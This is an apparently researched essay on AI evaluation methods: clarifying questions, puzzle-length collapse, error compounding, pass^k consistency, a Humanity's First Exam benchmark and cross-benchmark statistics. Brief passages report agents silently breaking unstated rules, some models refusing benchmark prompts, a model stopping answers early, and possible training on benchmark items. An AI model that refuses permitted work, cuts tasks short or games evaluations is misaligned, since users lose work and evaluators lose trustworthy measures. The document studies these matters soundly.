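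For GPT-5.6 Luna this is 43/69, or 62%, and for GLM-5.3 Flash it is 34/66, or 52%. Of the nine models tested with questions, GPT-6 Astra did best with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither model did the version with all requirements given, so we can't tell how many of their failures came from poor questions rather than programming mistakes. Astra also helped create the tasks, which might have given it an advantage.

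The instructions in this test told the agents to clarify important details, so it measures how well they ask more than whether they notice that they need to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether agents notice missing information, using gaps that become apparent only as the work proceeds. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, no frontier model recovered more than a fraction of its performance with full information. Reinforcement learning improved the judgment of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the improvement carried over between software engineering and database queries. This transfer is better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on the kind of task used in training.

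How agents fail depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete or ambiguous ones, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often. When a rule was unclear or missing, they completed it almost as often as with complete instructions, but their compliance with the intended rules fell by 73 points.

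Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal counted as not having finished. The researchers also held agents to rules that nobody had told them, and breaking such a rule is a failure of judgment only if the agent had some reason to suspect it existed. Even so, the researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would have done little to prevent the violations. The violations are a problem for users, who cannot tell from a finished task whether the agent broke a rule along the way.

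Agents may find it easier to ask about missing information when they can see the alternatives. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents often asked which of several servers or files the user meant, but tended to guess or put off the work when the purpose of a request was vague. They did not ask more often when an action could do more damage. One model asked three times as often in one agent program as in another, possibly because the first gave it a dedicated tool for asking the user.

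### When a default is better than a question

One objection to all of these tests is that a sensible default can be more helpful than a question. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe without saying how many people will eat probably wants a recipe for about four, and can easily double it. Too many questions can also waste a user's effort without improving the result, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes.

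We can compare the costs directly. Let *q* be the probability that the default is what the user wants, *L* the cost of a wrong default, and *c* the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*

If a default is right 80% of the time and answering a question takes the user one minute, asking makes sense when a mistake would waste more than five minutes. By this rule, an AI should use a default for the pancakes but ask before starting a week of programming. It should also ask for the dog's weight before calculating a dose of medicine, because no single weight is likely enough to be a safe default and an overdose could be serious. *LHAW* (2026), which presents a method for removing information from long agent tasks, similarly treats gaps as benign if the agent can fill them by exploring its surroundings. Its discussion recommends asking only when the information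 is worth the interruption.

An agent may also be able to avoid the choice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that search existing records for the missing fact and keep working on other parts of the task while they wait for a reply.

Stating an assumption about missing information doesn't always lead to a better answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write long reports. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing the gaps. In three of four comparisons, report quality fell more when they noticed a gap and stated an assumption than when they didn't notice. This doesn't mean that stating an assumption made the reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the larger gaps, which were harder to fill correctly. Stating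 an assumption also lets the reader spot and correct a wrong one, which a single report's quality score doesn't measure.

The scoring could also penalize reasonable defaults. Wen and colleagues graded each report by how well it answered the original, complete question. If someone removes the time period from a question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic, a report that covers all years may answer the shortened question well and still lose points. The objection about defaults is strongest in cases like this, where the shortened question still has a sensible answer. It is much weaker for the problem about James or the dog's dose, where any single number would be a guess. Evaluators can make the scoring fairer by first having several people answer the incomplete question. If most of them make the same assumption, that assumption is a reasonable default, and a model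 that makes it should not lose points.

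## Puzzles that can be made longer step by step

Some puzzles supply every fact the solver needs, and evaluators can make them as long as they like. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the rest on top of it. This takes at least

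2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The rules and the method stay the same at every size. A model that has only memorized the three-disk solution will fail with four disks, but one that has learned the method should be able to continue, at least until it makes a slip. A program can check every move, so evaluators can also see where the first error occurs.

### The Illusion of Thinking

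*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, uses the Tower of Hanoi and three other such puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

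"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

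The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, with most of their token limit unused. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

The differences between puzzles are more relevant to whether an ability is general. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer river crossings in training. River crossings may also be harder because each move takes more thought, while anyone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can easily work out the next move.

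### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse resulted mostly from the test design. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within a 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution does not. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short well before they have to, and cites one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Goedecke similarly explains the drop in reasoning effort by saying that a model works through a puzzle that takes a few dozen moves but doesn't start on one that takes thousands.

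However, the models also made wrong moves, usually long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, at around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave an unfinished list of correct moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so lack of room was not the main problem there either.

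### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. They have now removed the impossible puzzles, and point out that most models already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle has an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor travels with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rule. Size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when it also changes which methods work. Gemini had little trouble with the boat for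 two that Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so the early failure they reported was not common to all reasoning models of the time.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but because the program is a standard textbook exercise, it is only weak evidence that they could have worked the method out. Shojaee and colleagues make this point to defend their ban on tools. For a user who just wants the puzzle solved, a correct program is better than a list of 32,767 moves.

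The program result also fits the finding that supplying the algorithm doesn't help. If a model already knows the method but fails because it makes mistakes carrying it out, a reminder will make little difference. The same test on Checker Jumping is less informative, because the algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves and backs up when they fail. A model that followed it would still have to search for the solution.

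### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of its other moves, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks is

*p* raised to the power (2ⁿ − 1)

The table shows this chance for three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
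| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a constant error rate of one in a thousand moves produces a steep fall in success between 8 and 12 disks. This can happen even if the model's method doesn't stop working at any particular size.

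Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops. They expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually, so they took the drops as a sign of brittle pattern matching. But they also give the compounding formula, which predicts a sudden drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm but occasionally slips.

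A constant error rate doesn't explain every result, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for 10, so Claude failed on a sequence of moves it had produced correctly for the smaller puzzle. Luck may explain part of this difference, but the model may also have approached the larger puzzle differently.

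Shojaee and colleagues considered whether random sampling caused the errors. DeepSeek R1 had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with randomness on but failed at eight disks with it turned off, so unlucky sampling is not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, and those mistakes are also more likely to ruin a longer solution.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits real results poorly because errors at different steps are related. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. In the simplest version of their formula, with two possible directions of error, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

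1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

where *r* measures the model's noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200, so this formula predicts an even sharper drop.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their explanation on the Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disks' labels to make memorized solutions useless and supplied a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and the curve matched their formula. The fit supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro until they made the model use one fixed procedure. They suspect the model had been switching methods between short and long numbers.

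### Measuring how long a model can continue

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for planning altogether. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words from the list and asked for the running total. With a constant accuracy *p* per step, the length a model can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

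A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a puzzle of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a puzzle of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that a model succeeds equally often on tasks ten times as long.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the conversation contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger did not solve this. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were not affected.

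The researchers also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, differences that an ordinary benchmark could hardly detect. The task is easier than a puzzle in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

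Sinha and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. This is a strong reply to the claim that the collapse reveals a missing ability. But whatever we call the failure, it is still a problem for someone who needs a procedure carried out correctly.

### A million moves without an error

If small errors cause the collapse, checking each step should postpone it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and asked it for one move at a time, giving it the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

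If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about one time in a billion, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The system made every move correctly.

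The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, and their software tracked the position and corrected occasional errors. The model itself had not become better at reasoning. A longer solution can therefore come entirely from a better setup, much as better memory features raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails in Checker Jumping. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right but repeatedly made the same mistake on a few. They usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which may be why similar mistakes are rarer there. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers too, but didn't test it.

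They instead had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighboring positions. With 12 checkers of each color, this raised o4-mini's success rate to 56%, from 16% with ordinary voting. With 17 of each color, the puzzle takes 323 moves, and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved it 80% of the time.

### Current models and less regular tasks

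The puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. In Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called the Apple results "wrong", blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He cited no new puzzle results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University agreed that newer models can keep going longer, but said the progress is uneven and that they probably haven't learned the underlying algorithms in most cases. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that current models can stay accurate over many moves, even when they have to discover the rules themselves.

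We still can't tell from a larger maximum size what improved. Suppose one model solves the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks half the time, and its successor does the same with 12. By the compounding formula, the error rate per move has fallen from about 0.27% to 0.017%. Practice on that puzzle or a general improvement in accuracy could explain the drop, but a general improvement should also appear on other puzzles. Utsho and colleagues report that gains on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others.

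Even a gain across many puzzles would measure progress on only part of what makes real tasks difficult. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are a "narrow slice" of reasoning. The puzzles are stricter than most work because one illegal move ruins the solution, while a programmer can find and fix a mistake. They are also simpler because the rules are complete and a program can check every move. In a long software project, several plans may be equally good, and much of the difficulty is deciding what the steps should be.

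## Families of related questions and repeated attempts

Small error rates add up over the moves of a single Tower of Hanoi solution and also over separate tasks, which matters to anyone who relies on a model for the same kind of work every day. An average score doesn't show how often these errors will cause trouble.

Suppose two models both score 90% on 100 questions. The first always answers the same 90 correctly and gets the other 10 wrong. The second has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time. If we ask every question four times, the first model gets all four attempts right on 90% of the questions, but the second does so on only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Users of the first model can learn which questions to avoid. They can't predict the second model's mistakes, but can catch most of them by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

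### Success once and success every time

Programmers often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense when a program can test the attempts and pick one that works. A customer-service agent has to get every conversation right, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which equals pass@k when *k* is 1.

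If a model attempts an item *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of these leave out the mistake, so pass^4 is 1/3. Pass@4 is 1, because any four attempts include a success. Evaluators then average these figures over all items.

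In τ-bench, an agent helps simulated customers of an online store or an airline, following the company's rules and using software tools to look up and change records. An attempt succeeds if the records end up exactly right and the agent has told the customer everything required. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the store's tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. That is far more than the 2% we would expect if every task had the same 61% chance of success, so GPT-4o must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

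*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency separately from ability. The same calculation with eight attempts gives GPT-4o a ratio of about 0.41. A model that solved the same 10% of tasks on every attempt and no others would get a perfect ratio of 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the success rate.

### Many cases of one skill

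Repeating a question, as Wunderlich did ten times with the car wash question, shows whether a model's answer is stable. To find out whether the model has the underlying skill, evaluators need a task family, a group of closely related items that test that skill.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, an early method for writing such groups, adapted from software testing. The tester lists the skills a task requires, such as understanding negation or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. The first type uses simple cases of the skill, often generated from a template. The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a place name, much like the name changes in GSM-Symbolic. The third makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the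 model rate the message as more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. RoBERTa, a language model from before GPT-3, scored 94.8% on a standard benchmark for this task but misjudged 30% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged at least 98% of them. Some other failures are less meaningful. For example, RoBERTa got 95% of negated neutral sentences wrong, but its training examples for this task were all either positive or negative, so it had never learned to answer "neutral".

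Reporting a separate failure rate for each skill makes it easier to see whether a new version of a model has improved only on one skill, such as negation, or also on skills that need different training examples.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that combines task families with repeated attempts, which Google DeepMind launched on November 24, 2026. It has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts cover 20 skills, including counting objects, sorting lists and following unusual instructions, and 316 of them include an image.

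The team first collected widely shared examples of models failing at easy tasks, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each family started with one of these new questions, called a seed. A seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, need no special knowledge, and make a leading model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. For each seed, the team wrote four variants with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture, and kept only those that at least one of seven models had failed.

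This produced 315 complete families. Kelly and colleagues removed 64 because fewer than three of four people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar flaws. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family. They published 28 families and kept the other 108 private.

The table shows one of the published families. Each prompt comes with its own image of colored letters.

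| Prompt | What the model has to name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The color of the second letter of each word, skipping one-letter words | Red, green, purple, orange, green, red |
| Variant 1 | The color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign | Green, yellow, white, blue, blue |
| Variant 2 | The color of every vowel in a phrase | Red, blue, green, black |
| Variant 3 | The color of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard | Green, red, blue, green, blue |

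The variants differ by more than their wording. Finding the second consonant, for example, takes an extra step.

Every model attempted each prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues combine the results for the four prompts in a family as follows:

family pass@k = 1 − (product of the four values of 1 − pass@k)

family pass^k = product of the four values of pass^k

With *k* = 4, family pass@4 is the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, four at each prompt. Family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 succeed. This standard is so strict that a model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right has a family pass^4 of only 1/3.

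The table shows seven of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
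| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Smaller differences near the top could be due to chance. For example, Gemini 4 Neon leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 5.3 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

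### Do the errors cluster?

Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

If the errors cluster so strongly that the model gets each family either completely right or completely wrong, the figure rises to 97%. If no family contains more than one error, it falls only to 88%. Independent errors therefore give almost the lowest result possible for a given average, and a higher result is a sign of clustering.

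A model with 97% accuracy on each of 16 independent attempts would have a family pass^4 of about 61%. The top five models scored much higher because their mistakes tended to recur on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case, with pass@4 and pass^4 almost equal, so it answered nearly every prompt correctly on every attempt or on none. It consistently failed about 11 of the 544 prompts, which is enough to explain almost all of the 7.6% of families it missed. Asking Astra one of these questions again would usually produce another wrong answer.

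This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. Kelly and colleagues base it on the near-perfect family pass@4 scores, but a model gets credit on that measure for solving any one of the four prompts once, even if it can't solve the others. In their own breakdown, about half of the models' average shortfall on family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model never solved and half from prompts it solved only sometimes.

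Failures cluster much less across different prompts in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%. If failures on different prompts were independent, its score on whole families would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, and its actual score was 80.5%. When a top-12 model made any mistakes in a family, they were usually on only one of the four prompts. A model that couldn't name the colors of letters at all should have failed several prompts in the family about letter colors.

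Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three prompts combined. The variant must be harder for models in some way, even though the team judged its logic to be the same. People tried only the seeds, so it is unknown whether the variant is also harder for them. On average, however, the best models did about equally well on seeds and variants.

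### Seeing and reasoning

A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudged positions or directions accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. A second model attributed almost the same share to visual perception. We would expect many visual errors because 58% of the prompts include an image, but the scores show the same weakness. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families without images and between 64% and 89% on families with them.

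The benchmark therefore partly tests visual perception. In mathematics and following procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 98.3%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. The models as a group still make some reasoning errors. In 8% of their wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail.

Scores by skill can also show how a new model has improved. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on family pass^4, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. The gain was 41 points on spatial tasks and 32 on other visual tasks, but 12.5 on mathematics and procedures and only 2 on reasoning and language. Most of the gain came from better handling of images and spatial relations, which an overall score would not show. Both models came out before Google published any of the prompts, so training on the public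 set can't explain the gain.

More reasoning time helps mainly with text. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 stayed at 97.9%, while its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The extra reasoning made Astra solve prompts more consistently, but didn't increase the number it could solve.

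A change in effort can also reverse a ranking. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting, while Astra rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. The two low settings are not equivalent, however, because Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens and Astra used 14.

### How people did

People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, without calculators or other tools. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts, although their scores also include the variants. The human figure is probably too high because, as with CORE-100, the team used the same people's answers to choose the questions. Before this filtering, people answered 80.3% of the seeds correctly.

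Nobody measured family pass^4 for people, but someone who gets each question right 90.8% of the time and makes errors independently would get four in a row right about 68% of the time. By this rough estimate, the best models are already more consistent than people working quickly with pen and paper. A score of 85.8% doesn't show that people would have scored 100%.

People and models made different mistakes. People were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on visual tasks, while the models showed the opposite pattern. When four people were asked about a treaty for an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. Someone who delegates a task because it looks easy may therefore be surprised by where a model fails, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than people overall.

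### Questions chosen because models failed them

The filtering makes the scores much lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. If 95 of every 100 easy questions never cause an error, and models get the other five wrong a fifth of the time, their overall error rate is 1%. Keeping only the questions that cause at least one error in 20 attempts, the number the five models made at each seed, would remove all of the first 95 and leave nearly all of the other five. The same models would then have an error rate of 20%.

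Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a more extreme example. Its organizers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, which is why models initially did so badly on it (University of Sydney, 2026). Humanity's First Exam required only that one model fail a question once, so the effect on scores should be smaller. We still can't use its scores to estimate how often a model fails at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and say their prompts were selected to expose blind spots.

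Requiring failures to be surprising also makes the prompts less typical. A miscounted row of coffee mugs makes a better social media post than a slightly wrong summary of an email, although the second mistake may be more common and more harmful.

Comparisons between developers may be biased too. Of the seven models used for filtering, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the filter selected more prompts that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. They may be better, but part of their lead could come from this imbalance. Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models were released after prompt collection ended and did about equally well on seeds and variants. This doesn't rule out a bias, because both seeds and variants had to pass the filter.

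Refusals also affect the comparison, because only Anthropic's models refused any prompts. Counting refusals as failures lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. That scoring is reasonable for measuring reliability, since the user gets no answer, but a refusal isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

The filter matters less when comparing successive models from the same developer if neither was used for filtering. On the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's models became more consistent on tasks of this type, but weaker evidence of general improvement, because the task types came from failures that had already spread on social media, and OpenAI could have trained on similar questions.

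### Training on whole families

A developer can also target a family of questions, though a family is harder to fix than a single question. The simplest way is to generate thousands of pictures with colored letters and train the model to name the colors. *CAST* (2026) describes a training method meant to make tool-using agents more reliable and evaluates it with pass^k on τ-bench. It also uses τ-trait, which adds customers with more varied behavior and tasks from telecommunications and online healthcare. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents on particular capabilities using a later version of τ-bench, then tests them on a different benchmark without further training. The added tests help show whether the training carries over.

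The best test depends on what the developer may have trained on. The table gives the simplest expected pattern for each kind of training, using the colored letters as an example.

| What improved the model | Published prompts | New variants of published prompts | Hidden families on colors | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing published prompts | Better | Same | Same | Same |
| Practicing variants of the published families | Better | Better | Same | Same |
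| Practicing many kinds of color questions | Better | Better | Better | Same |
| A general gain | Better | Better | Better | Better |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because training on one set of problems often helps a little with others. Spiesberger and colleagues, for instance, found that training on variants of Python exercises also improved performance on a separate Python benchmark.

To use hidden families in this way, evaluators have to report the scores on them separately. When Scale AI first published results for Humanity's Last Exam, it gave scores only for the public questions, not the private set. Kelly and colleagues' main scores combine all 136 families, 28 of which are published. A developer whose model scored 80% on every part of the benchmark could train it to solve those 28 perfectly and gain about 4 points overall.

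Even separate scores might not reveal this. With 28 public and 108 private families, the difference between two scores near 86% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. A model that starts at 86% can gain at most 14 points on the public families, so even a perfect score there would fall within that margin. More public families would make the comparison more precise. An outside organization could also hold the private families, since Google controls them and develops some of the models it tests.

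Google is also collecting new questions through a public contest, which runs until December 15 and offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If each edition contains only questions that the latest models fail, scores could stay low however much models improve. To measure progress, Google would have to test old and new models on the same edition and include some questions chosen without first checking whether any model failed them.

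## Statistics across many benchmarks

A new model usually gets tested on many benchmarks, and a model that does well on one difficult test tends to do well on others. We can estimate its score on one benchmark from its results on the rest. If its actual score is much higher, something other than general ability may have contributed.

### Separating ability from difficulty

We can't compare models by their average scores if they took different tests. A score of 60% on competition mathematics may reflect more ability than 90% on grade-school problems. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In a common version, the probability that a model solves an item is

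σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The mixed model that Długosz and colleagues used for variants of GSM8K questions is closely related to this method.

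The estimates can reveal suspicious answer patterns. Suppose that *a* is 2 and that ten items each have a difficulty 1.5 units above a model's ability. The model has about a 5% chance of solving each item, so if its successes are independent, it has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of solving five or more. A model that does so while missing many easier items may have trained on the difficult ones. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible items in SWE-bench Verified raised the same suspicion.

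### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

This check requires the result on every item, and many developers publish only averages. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar equation to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through others tested on both. The fit gives each AI model a single number on a capability scale. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

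The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random group of benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54, so no single benchmark accounts for the trend. The scale also explained 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of how long a software task models can complete, compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark.

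Progress seems to have sped up in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But in simulations where progress was steady, the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Suppose we want to check a single score on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and the model's capability is 0.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The equation predicts a score of σ(1), or 73%. If the model scores 90%, general ability would explain the extra 17 points only if the model were 0.6 units more capable, which is slightly more than a year's progress.

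A gap of 17 points is a reason to investigate, but it is not very unusual. The mean squared error that Ho and colleagues report corresponds to a typical error of about 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed, more than 100 of the 1,324 scores would have errors of at least 17 points.

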